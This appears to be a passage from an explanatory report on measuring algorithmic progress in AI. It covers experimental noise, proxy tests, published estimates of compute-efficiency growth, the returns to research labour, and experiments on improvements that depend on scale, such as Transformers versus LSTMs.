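In Weitzman's model, a searcher learns the exact value of an option by testing it once, but a laboratory that trains the same model twice with different random seeds gets two different scores. If the laboratory runs the old method and the new one n times each, and scores vary between seeds with standard deviation s, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n).

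By convention, a result counts as significant if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when the methods are equally good. To pass this threshold in 80% of attempts, the true gain d has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting d = (1.96 + 0.84) s√(2/n) and solving for n gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(s/d)²

If s is 0.5 percentage points on some benchmark and the true gain is 0.2 points, the laboratory needs about 98 runs of each method. At 300 GPU-hours a run, testing this one change takes around a fifth of the compute used for SmolLM3's main run. Halving the gain to 0.1 points quadruples the number of runs, to 392 of each method, while a gain of two points needs only one of each. Noise is therefore a serious obstacle if progress comes from many small improvements, but hardly matters if it comes from a few large ones.

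The calculation probably overstates what a laboratory needs, because statistical significance is a strict standard for a practical choice. If adopting a useless change does little harm, the laboratory can use whichever method scores better. In the example, one run of each method picks the better one 61% of the time, and ten runs of each pick it 81% of the time. Using the same seeds and data order for both methods can also reduce the number of runs needed. If this gives their scores a correlation of 0.75, 25 matched pairs of runs are about as informative as 98 unmatched pairs. A later section covers how noisy real training runs are.

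Comparing many candidates also inflates the winner's apparent gain, because the candidate with the highest score is usually lucky as well as good. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 useless changes once each against a precisely measured baseline. With s at 0.5 points, the best will appear to gain about 1.25 points. If the true gains instead have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the winner will appear to gain about 1.35 points on average, but its true gain will average only about 0.19. In an automated search that Cunningham and Shetty describe, the "improvements" included changes to the random seed, as one would expect from selecting on luck.

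Running the winner again with new seeds gives an unbiased estimate of its performance, as long as the laboratory ignores the original score. This takes little compute, since only one method needs the extra runs. But it won't recover a better candidate that scored low by chance in the first round, so it makes sense to retest several of the leaders.

Successive halving extends this idea. The laboratory gives every candidate a small test, drops the worse half, doubles the size of the test for the survivors, and repeats. With 64 candidates and a first test that uses one unit of resources, six rounds use 64 units each, or 384 in total. The two finalists each get a 32-unit test. Giving all 64 candidates a 32-unit test would take 2,048 units. If each larger test can continue from the previous one, the total for successive halving falls to 224.

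Theoretical work on evolutionary search also finds savings from taking the cost of tests into account. In this kind of search, a program makes random changes to a candidate and keeps those that do not make it worse. Lehre and Sutton (2023) show in *Runtime Analysis with Variable Cost* that the program can save a lot by choosing the candidate that costs less to test whenever two are equally good. On one standard problem with n settings, where cost and quality depend on different settings, this rule reduces the growth of total cost from n³ to n². They also analyse programs that can abandon a test that runs too long.

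Successive halving can lose a good method for good because it doesn't retest the methods it eliminates. If the larger tests are more repeats of the same experiment, a good method can be eliminated early by bad luck. If they are longer runs or bigger models, it can be eliminated because its advantage doesn't appear until those later tests, as happened with Review Residuals.

### When small tests transfer poorly

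A proxy test with no noise can still rank the wrong method first. If proxy gains and full-scale gains are jointly normal with correlation ρ, picking the best of n candidates by proxy yields, on average, ρ times the full-scale gain from picking with a perfect test.

The best of 100 candidates under a perfect test is 2.51 standard deviations above average. If the correlation ρ between proxy and full-scale results is 0.5, the candidate with the best proxy score is 1.25 standard deviations above average at full scale, about the same as the 1.27 from a perfect test of six candidates. Running more proxy tests helps little because the best score rises slowly with the number of candidates. The laboratory would have to screen more than two million candidates by proxy to match a perfect test of 100.

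A poor proxy is still useful as a filter. If the laboratory uses it to choose ten of the 100 candidates and then tests those ten perfectly, it gets about 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 if it chooses the ten at random. The laboratory therefore gets most of the benefit of testing everything at full scale with a tenth of the full-scale runs. But it still has to pay for those ten runs, and a near-frontier experiment may cost thousands of times as much as a proxy test.

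The next table shows the combined effect of noise and poor transfer. The laboratory can do 100 small runs and has more candidates than it can test. The noise in one run is as large as the spread of true gains at small scale, and these gains correlate at 0.5 with gains at full scale. Each row changes one thing and assumes the laboratory then makes the best use of its runs. The last column gives the average full-scale gain of the chosen method, in standard deviations.

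| Change | Best use of the runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 candidates, two runs each | 0.92 |
| Twice as many candidates available | 50 candidates, two runs each | 0.92 |
| Twice as many runs | 100 candidates, two runs each | 1.02 |
| Correlation raised to 0.6 | 50 candidates, two runs each | 1.10 |
| Half the noise in each run | 100 candidates, one run each | 1.12 |
| Candidates better by half a standard deviation on average | 50 candidates, two runs each | 1.42 |

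More ideas of the same quality would not increase this laboratory's gain. Doubling its compute raises the gain by about 11%, less than a modest improvement in its tests would. But if ideas are scarce, with only ten candidates and the same 100 runs, doubling the candidates raises the gain by 16%, while doubling the runs raises it by only 2%.

A laboratory can also use extra compute to run larger tests instead of more of them. Leaving noise aside, suppose a test that uses ten times as much compute correlates better with full-scale results. A laboratory with enough compute for 100 small tests at a correlation of 0.5 should switch to ten large ones if their correlation is above about 0.81. If it had ten times as much compute, that threshold would fall to about 0.65. Laboratories therefore have reason to put more of their compute into a limited number of large experiments as they grow.

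All these figures assume normal distributions. If a few methods in the pool have gains many times the typical one, and those gains already show up in small models, trying more candidates is much more valuable than the figures suggest. Some of the largest past improvements may have been of this kind, in which case assuming a normal distribution understates the value of testing many candidates on small models.

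### Judgement in place of experiments

A researcher who can predict which ideas will work raises the average quality of the candidates before any testing. The predictions can also improve the choice among candidates after testing. Suppose a researcher's guesses have a correlation of only 0.3 with full-scale gains, and their errors are unrelated to those of the proxy tests. Combining the guesses with the tests raises the correlation from 0.5, for the tests alone, to 0.55. The expected gain from 100 candidates is then 1.38 standard deviations, about the same as from 200 candidates using proxy tests alone.

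Even weak judgement can therefore replace a lot of computing power, but in practice its errors may not be independent of the errors in the proxy tests. A researcher whose intuitions come from years of small experiments will tend to like ideas that do well in small experiments. Such a researcher can still save compute by predicting the results of proxy tests, but can't correct for how poorly those results transfer to larger scales.

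Whether better judgement is possible depends on the problem. In the unfinished draft *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) pictures the possible methods as points on a landscape whose heights are unknown until tested. If each height is an independent random draw, an intelligent searcher needs as many tests as an unintelligent one, because the most either can do is avoid testing the same point twice. If only neighbouring points resemble one another, simple extrapolation is enough. Intelligence is valuable when the landscape has a deeper structure, so that results from many distant points can be combined to predict the height of an untested one.

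The undirected search in Kortum's model belongs to the random case, and Cunningham points out that under such a search a caveman would be as likely to invent the Transformer as a software engineer. He gives the optimisation of algorithms as an example of a structured landscape. Much of AI research does seem to have this structure. For instance, results on learning rates partly carry over from one network to another, and researchers can often explain why a change to the architecture should help. It is harder to say how much structure remains for a better researcher to exploit.

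Cunningham argues that AI can be useful even where evaluation is expensive, and he attributes the opposite view to Dean and Hassabis. An AI system can make evaluation cheaper, and it can also provide information about which options are worth testing. That information saves the most money where tests are most expensive, and one of his examples is a pretraining run.

A predictor has to learn from past results, which are scarce when tests are costly. A laboratory may have thousands of results from small models but only a handful of clean comparisons near the frontier. Its researchers, human or AI, could become very good at predicting the outcome of small experiments without learning much about which methods work at full scale.

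## What the historical record says about the contribution of research labour

Testing these models against history requires measuring how fast compute efficiency has risen and how fast research inputs have grown. Published estimates of both vary widely. Even exact figures would not separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of more chips, because the two increased together.

### Two ways to measure progress from past models

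One method tracks the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability level. A researcher finds the first model to reach that level and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before it, then fits a line to their compute over time. Ho, in an essay for Epoch AI, calls this "lines on a graph". The method assumes very little about how compute produces capability, but few models qualify at any one level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried ten levels, with six to twelve models at each. The yearly fall in required compute ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold.

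Comparing models released close together can give absurd estimates of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

The other method fits an equation to many models at once. The Rosetta Stone paper first combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, for each of 179 models. (Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.) The paper then assumes

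C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. If b rises by Δb, a developer can keep C the same and cut F by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Among models at the capability frontier, b rose by about 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, required compute fell by exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold, each year.

The result depends heavily on k. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must account for more of the observed improvement. The paper estimates k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained four sizes of model in each generation with the same recipe. Estimating k from each generation separately gives yearly rates of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold. The capability scores draw on 1,324 benchmark results, but the rate of progress depends largely on these 12 models.

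Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply a similar method to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Within two model families, a 1% rise in training compute raised the time horizon by about 0.454%. In a rough version of their calculation, the horizon doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. At that elasticity, this requires about 14 times as much effective compute each year. If training compute grew fourfold, algorithmic progress supplied the remaining factor of 3.5, which matches the paper's estimate.

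### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), the earliest of the main estimates for language models, estimated that the compute required fell about threefold a year. Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate, which uses trend lines at fixed capability levels, is much higher. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess was tenfold a year.

| Estimate | Data and method | Yearly fall in required compute | Interval |
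|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models from 2012 to 2023, pretraining only; mainly a fitted model | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining; lines at fixed capability | Median 16×; overall judgement 20× | 2–200× (80%, for the judgement) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 38 benchmarks, mostly pretraining; fitted model | 6× | 1–50× (range of 95% intervals across three model families) |
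| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | METR time horizons, excluding Chinese models; fitted model | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement covering all training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The estimate in the first row once looked much more precise. According to Forethought, the 2024 paper reported that efficiency doubled about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of between 1.8 and 5.3. A later calculation on updated data gave the same central estimate but raised the upper end of the interval to a yearly factor of 64.

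The rise from 3× to 10× in the table isn't good evidence that progress has sped up, because the estimates cover different things. The 2024 paper excludes post-training, the stage after a model's main training on general text, but Ho's judgement includes it. Developers publish little about how much compute they use for post-training, so nobody has a reliable trend. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a one-off gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Anthropic has put post-training progress at about threefold a year, but describes the figure as informal and gives no reasoning for it.

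Some acceleration may still be real. The Rosetta Stone paper finds that frontier capability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But in simulated data with no acceleration, the paper's method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Faster capability growth could also come from more compute.

### When better laboratories also use more compute

Parker Whitfill objects that Ho's statistical models treat all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given date, although some clearly have better algorithms and data than others. If the laboratories with better methods also use more compute, the models attribute gains from those methods to compute.

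Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds one unit of capability. A leading laboratory trains with ten times as much compute as a follower, and its methods are three times as efficient. Its effective compute is therefore 30 times as large, which puts it 1.48 units ahead. An analyst who assumes that the two laboratories' methods are equally efficient will attribute the whole lead to compute, and so overestimate the effect of compute. If both laboratories quadruple their compute and triple their efficiency every year, the analyst will estimate that efficiency grows only 1.3-fold a year.

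The error can also go the other way. If the follower's methods are instead twice as efficient as the leader's, the leader is only 0.7 units ahead, and the fit understates the effect of compute. Estimated efficiency then grows almost ninefold a year, when the true figure is still threefold. Ho accepts the objection and calls it potentially devastating. He says the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of his paper's estimate. If he means the logarithmic growth rate, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13%.

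The Rosetta Stone paper partly addresses this by using model families, since models from one developer with one recipe don't differ in the quality of their methods. In its appendix, estimating k from all models together lowers the yearly rate at the capability frontier from sixfold to 2.7-fold, while a regression that includes each model's release date gives twentyfold. All three estimates use the same capability scores, so most of the difference between them comes from how much of the progress is attributed to compute.

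### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

The compute needed to match GPT-2 gives a check that doesn't depend on k, because it compares training runs that reach the same loss. As the first section reported, Cunningham and colleagues put the fall at 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Over seven years, a threefold yearly rate would have produced a fall of about 2,200-fold, a sixfold rate 280,000-fold, and a tenfold rate ten million-fold. (The dollar cost also reflects the price of computing, so only the fall in operations measures algorithmic progress.)

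This record is easier to interpret than the statistical estimates, but it covers only one small model and one measure of quality. It leaves out post-training and any gains that appear only in much larger runs. Ho's essay also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Ho calculates a somewhat higher yearly rate from the difference, two to five times.

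Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, compute efficiency would have risen about a million-fold at tenfold a year, compared with about 240-fold at 2.5-fold a year. Ho doubts that changes in model design could explain a factor of a million, since the two models' algorithms are not that different. He considers two other explanations. One is better data, and the other is that some improvements save more compute in larger runs, which the next section examines.

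### How much of the gain is better data

Ho credits Beren Millidge with the best argument that data accounts for most of the gain. Developers used to train on largely uncurated web text. They now filter and process it heavily, choose the mixture carefully, and add synthetic text, which other models generate to target the tasks developers want a model to do well. Millidge cites Microsoft's small Phi models as one example of what synthetic data can achieve. As with distillation, though, the measured saving is too large if it leaves out the compute of the model that generated the text.

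Spending on data fits this account. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion, and Ho says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including reinforcement learning environments, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. Data could also help explain why benchmark-based estimates tend to be higher than the GPT-2 figure. Developers can target data at the skills that benchmarks test, which may do little to reduce loss on general text.

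The timing of recent progress also suggests that better data was responsible. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than methods that only help in larger runs.

There is some evidence on the other side. The Rosetta Stone paper leaves out models known to be distilled from larger ones and still finds a sixfold yearly rate. Including them lowers the rate slightly, to fivefold, although one would expect it to rise if distillation were a major source of the measured gain. This is a weak test, because laboratories rarely disclose how much synthetic data they use, so the remaining models may also have been trained on a lot of it. Ho and his co-authors also tried to separate past gains from better use of data from those due to better use of a model's parameters. Most of the gain appeared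 to come from data, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. Ho thinks data matters a great deal but isn't convinced that the numbers add up.

If Millidge is right, the labour behind algorithmic progress includes many people who wouldn't be counted as machine-learning researchers. They write examples, grade answers, build filters and design practice environments. AI systems already do part of this work when they generate synthetic data. The type of labour also matters for the compute claim, because Ho suggests that laboratories might keep making progress by building better environments even without larger training runs, though he doesn't know how far that could go. Developers would still have to train on new data to find out whether it helps.

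### Growth in inputs and the returns to research

Figures for research staff are scarce. Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, while Tadepalli gives 2.4-fold for AI laboratories. Computing power has grown faster. Whitfill and colleagues drew on OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data to estimate how much compute OpenAI used for experiments and training from 2018 to 2025. This compute grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon of OpenAI's models, which suggests growth of a little over threefold a year.

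The returns to research, r, are the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, as derived earlier. The next table combines three rates of progress with four measures of effort.

| Yearly growth in research effort | r if efficiency grows 3× a year | r if 6× | r if 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (OpenAI staff) | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 2.4× (Tadepalli's figure for laboratory staff) | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
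| 3× (people and chips, as Cunningham and colleagues assume) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 4× (a round figure for compute) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

In every row, r is 2.1 times as high for tenfold progress as for threefold progress. If effort triples each year, Ho's 80% interval for the rate of progress gives values of r from 0.6 to 3.6. The choice of input matters more than the choice between threefold and tenfold progress, since r is three times as high for OpenAI's staff as for fourfold growth in compute. The formula also assumes steady growth, so a recent jump to tenfold progress would not support the higher values.

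*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains why it is hard to choose the right measure of research effort. For chess programs, one could count only the people working on leading engines, or everyone who writes game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, which lowers the estimate of r. Spending can mislead too, since doubling a budget doesn't double research if wages rise or the new recruits are less productive. The paper also warns that a count of researchers can miss growth in the computing power available for experiments.

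Despite that warning, researcher counts are the usual input. Forethought lists Epoch AI's central estimates of r for several fields. The estimate for computer vision, which uses the number of researchers in the field, is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The others are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. For large language models, Forethought mentions only a preliminary internal analysis, in which r was at least as high as for computer vision.

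In their Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that r for AI software is roughly 1 to 4. Their estimate is higher than the figure for vision because post-training gains multiply those from training algorithms, and because efficiency measures miss some new capabilities. Each factor might raise r by up to a factor of two. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, since growing computing power may have produced some of the progress that their method attributes to researchers. The size of this cut isn't based on any measurement, and it puts much of the range below 1.

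Ho thinks a higher rate of progress should raise published values of r, because many of them rest on the threefold estimate. But he also thinks the values should be lowered because gains from larger training runs were credited to research effort. He doesn't claim to know which correction is bigger.

### Researchers and computing power grew together

Suppose research labour generally grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff did, while experiment compute grows fourfold and efficiency triples. Let research effort be L^α E^(1−α), where L is labour, E is experiment compute and α is the weight on labour. For any α between 0 and 1, some value of r fits these growth rates exactly. The table shows four of these fits and what each predicts if labour and compute stop growing together.

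| Weight on labour, α | r that fits the history | Long-run yearly growth in efficiency if compute stops growing | Eventual gain from ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 3× | 220× |
| 0.67 | 1.4 | 1.6× | 9× |
| 0.33 | 1.0 | 1.2× | 2.2× |
| 0 | 0.8 | Falls towards 1× | None |

The last column compares efficiency with its previous trend, after progress has had time to adjust. Ten times as many researchers eventually raise efficiency to 220 times the trend if labour is the only input, but have no effect if compute is the only input. More years of the same steady growth would not help distinguish between the rows.

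Staff and compute don't grow perfectly smoothly, so a statistician could try to estimate their separate effects from years when one of them departed from its trend. This takes far more data than the field has. If the logarithms of staff and compute have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error on the effect of each is about seven times what it would be if they were unrelated, and recovering the lost precision takes about 50 times as many observations.

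Data are also scarce, which adds to the difficulty of separating labour from compute. Erdil and colleagues point out that fitting the three constants in the Jones equation takes at least four measurements of efficiency, and more if the data are noisy. They propose testing whether including a measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. They report that it is common for no measure to pass this basic test. Research may still contribute in these cases, but the data are too sparse and noisy to show how much.

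Irregular progress also makes r harder to estimate. The open-source chess engine Stockfish has a detailed record from 2013 to 2024, but its efficiency jumped in 2020, when developers added a neural network. A model that allows only for small random fluctuations can give biased estimates when the data contain such a jump. Erdil and colleagues show that even the choice of how noise enters the equation can substantially change the estimate of r. AI research probably has the same problem, because it also has rare large advances, such as the Transformer.

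### Two accounts of growth with opposite assumptions

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) model research output as proportional to K^0.2 L^0.8, where K is the stock of computing power and L is labour, measured as the number of computer scientists and systems analysts. In this model, a 10% rise in labour raises output by about 8%, and a 10% rise in computing power raises it by about 2%. They find that the model is a reasonable fit to several decades of data on AI papers, patents, chess ratings and benchmark results.

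Douglas and Verstyuk took the 0.8 from payroll's share of value added in the US scientific research and development industry, not from any of those records. In a competitive market, an input's share of income equals its elasticity in a model of this form. But the industry covers all kinds of science, and most of it doesn't buy computing power on the scale of an AI laboratory. The good fit therefore shows that 0.8 is compatible with the record, but the table above suggests that this is a weak test.

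Even in this model, computing power accounts for much of the growth. Computing power doubles about every two years, so K^0.2 doubles every ten, which is how fast papers and patents have grown. Growth in labour should have made them grow faster still, but in the last decade they usually fell below the model's predictions. One possible reason is that the model has no term for ideas becoming harder to find. Benchmark performance grew faster, doubling about every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that this is because AI's share of all computing power rose, which their measure of K doesn't capture. Nvidia's revenue, for instance, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

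Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite assumption. In their main model, experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. If compute for experiments and compute for training grow at the same rate, g, then in the long run

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + r) × g

The 1 stands for the direct effect of larger training runs, and the r for the effect of better algorithms that come from more experiments. Halving g halves the growth of the time horizon, whatever r is. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, the paper forecasts that AI systems will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its past rate.

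The paper acknowledges that it assumes compute is the bottleneck. It tests whether the time horizon rises with training compute at a similar slope across model families. The data fit that prediction fairly well, but they provide no evidence about whether researchers or experiments produced the better algorithms.

An appendix adds human labour to the model, with a weight of 0.67 within research effort. If r is 0.95 and staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is surprisingly small given labour's large weight.

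Labour has contributed little because staff numbers have grown slowly. With these values, staff growth adds 0.454 × 0.95 × 0.67 × ln 1.6, or about 0.14, to the yearly logarithmic growth of the time horizon. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows at about 1.19 on the same scale, so labour accounts for about 11% of the total. Compute accounts for the other 89%, so halving its growth reduces the horizon's growth by about 44%. Compute's share is so large because it grows faster than staff and contributes through both larger training runs and experiments.

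The appendix's values don't fit well with the rest of the paper. If compute grows fourfold a year, they imply that efficiency rises 2.1-fold a year, while the paper estimates 3.5-fold. Raising r to about 1.6 brings the implied figure up to the paper's estimate. Labour then accounts for around a fifth of the growth in the time horizon, and halving the growth of compute cuts the time horizon's growth by about 40%.

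The 45% figure is compatible with extra labour having a large effect, because an input can matter a great deal and still explain little of past growth if it barely grew. In the appendix's model, staff growth of 1.6-fold a year eventually raises compute efficiency 1.35-fold a year. If research labour instead grew tenfold a year, as it might if AI systems did the work, it would eventually raise efficiency 4.3-fold a year. This prediction depends on the model's equation, which sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, to 1 and so assumes no ceiling on what labour can add. Labour has never grown that much faster than compute at an AI laboratory, so the historical record can't show whether the equation would still hold.

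## Experiments on whether improvements depend on scale

Researchers can still train models with old methods, so they can compare old and new methods at several sizes instead of relying on historical models, which differed in both method and budget. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team at MIT led by Hans Gundlach used such experiments to try to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute efficiency of pretraining rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The gains measured in small models account for less than a factor of ten of that increase. The team argues that most of the rest came from two changes whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

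### Removing one component at a time

The team began with ablations, which remove or swap one component of a training method to measure what it contributes. The baseline was a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. For each variant, the team tuned the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model's parameters, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach.

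| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalising the input to each layer instead of its output | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

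These gains don't simply multiply. When the team put four of the old components back at once, multiplying the separate results gave a predicted 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. An old component may do worse in a modern design than it did with the components it was designed for, so testing components one at a time overstates their value. The measurement is also rough. The 1.33 comes from fitted trend lines, and comparing individual training runs gives a 2.7-fold loss.

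Three other improvements are hard to test in small models or to measure by loss, so the team took estimates from the literature. The estimated gain is at most twofold for mixture-of-experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token), 1.68-fold for better tokenizers (which split text into fragments), and up to threefold for better data selection. Moving from the leading design before the Transformer to the modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain in the team's own small runs. The four gains multiply to about 80, which leaves a factor of about 275 unexplained.

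### Two lines with different slopes

The older design is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The team trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, and tuned learning rates for both. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The Transformer's advantage nearly quadrupled across models that are all tiny by current standards.

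Some loss is irreducible because no model can predict text perfectly. The team puts this part at 1.9 and subtracts it. The remaining loss falls roughly as a power of compute, so each method's results lie near a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The slope is about −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Because the Transformer's line is steeper, the horizontal distance between the lines, which is the compute saving, widens as compute grows.

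If the Transformer trains with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067) to match it. Dividing by C gives the Transformer's advantage:

gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. By contrast, the lines for the modern Transformer and the one with old components are nearly parallel, as are the lines for the two optimizers. The small improvements seem to save the same factor of compute at every size, at least in the range tested.

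When slopes differ, the measured rate of progress also depends on the method chosen as the reference. Suppose developers invent nothing new and keep using the same Transformer with mixture-of-experts, but make their runs larger each year. Its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, according to the paper's first version, but would stay at twofold relative to an ordinary Transformer.

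### Accounting for the 22,000-fold gain

The second scale-dependent improvement is a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most additional compute into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study concluded in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach's team assumed the Chinchilla result was correct and calculated how much compute the earlier advice wastes. The two recommendations nearly agree at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested but differ more in larger runs. At 2023 compute levels, switching to the Chinchilla recommendation reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. This estimate assumes that developers had followed the earlier advice, and for many models nobody outside the laboratory knows whether they did.

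Extrapolated to 2023, the improvements together give a 3,360-fold gain. Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer trained on the earlier recipe contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of about 2.6. Since these factors multiply, the team calculates shares from their logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, account for ln(352 × 3.7) / ln 3,360, or 88%, and everything else accounts for the other 12%.

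Several of these figures have changed since the paper first appeared.

| Figure | First version, November 2025 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| The same at a loss of 4.4 | 26× | 29× |
| The same at 2017 compute levels | 91× | 77× |
| LSTM to Transformer on the earlier recipe, at 2023 levels | 725× | 352× |
| Chinchilla correction, at 2023 levels | 3.7× | 3.7× |
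| Total gain, 2012 to 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Scale-dependent share of the total | 89% | 88% |

In the first version, the Transformer reached the two losses with about 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. The current version includes LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters, compared with 11.2 million in the first. The total has halved and the small-scale measurements have changed by a quarter or less, but the scale-dependent share has hardly changed. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared in 2026, still gives the earlier total of 6,930.

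The 3,360-fold gain falls short of the estimated 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5. Tokenizers and data selection, which the team left out of the total because the estimates are so uncertain, could account for a factor of five. This near match is weak confirmation because the 22,000-fold figure is also uncertain. The team notes that accounting for Whitfill's objection about better laboratories using more compute might reduce it about tenfold. The true gain would then be around 2,200-fold, which is less than the 3,360-fold gain found in the experiments.

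### Limits of the extrapolation

The largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The first version put frontier compute in 2023 at 1.3 × 10²² operations, about 65,000 times as much. No experiment shows that the lines stay straight between those two scales.

Even if they do, small errors in the exponents have large effects. With the measured exponents, the Transformer's advantage grows about 73-fold between those two sizes. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.075 instead of 0.067, it would grow only 14-fold. The current version gives a sensitivity range of 485-fold to 35,860-fold for the total.

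The LSTM's line may be too flat because few people have tried to scale LSTMs well. The field took years to learn how to scale Transformers, and one team couldn't repeat that effort for an older design. As a caution, Gundlach's team notes that researchers long thought stochastic gradient descent inherently inferior for training Transformers, until later work found settings that closed most of the gap. However, the Transformer's lead might have been wider on longer texts, because the training sequences were only 128 tokens long and put little demand on the LSTM's memory.

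Other studies disagree on whether architecture affects the slope. The paper cites one of speech models that found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs, and two broader ones that found little difference between architectures or optimizers.

The team may also be wrong to treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that estimates a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grows with compute. Using the sevenfold estimate instead would raise the 2023 total to almost 12,000-fold and the scale-dependent share to about 97%. But these gains partly reflect recipes developed after 2023, so they probably apply better to recent models than to those from the period the team studied.

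These experiments measure only pretraining loss, so they leave out post-training, which produced much of the recent improvement in capabilities. Forethought thinks it rather likely that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also works better at scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models level off sooner than large ones. But nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute, and a clean experiment would be hard to design because this training comes after several other stages that also affect the result. The benefit of data selection may instead shrink with scale. One study that Forethought cites found that filtering the training text helps at low compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

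### Benefiting from a method and discovering it

A laboratory needs large runs to get the full benefit of a method that saves more compute at larger scales, but it may be able to find the method with small runs. At a loss of 5.3, the Transformer was already almost eight times as efficient as the LSTM, so a researcher with a very small budget could have seen that it was better. That researcher could not have obtained an advantage of several hundredfold, and perhaps could not even have guessed at one.

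Henry Josephson, then a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, argued for the stronger claim in a May 2025 guest essay for Epoch AI. He and his colleagues surveyed the history of several model families. They called an advance compute-independent if it helps small models and keeps helping, perhaps more, as models grow, and compute-dependent if it helps only with a lot of compute and may do nothing or even harm in small models. Josephson classed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention as compute-dependent, and estimated that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He thought these advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

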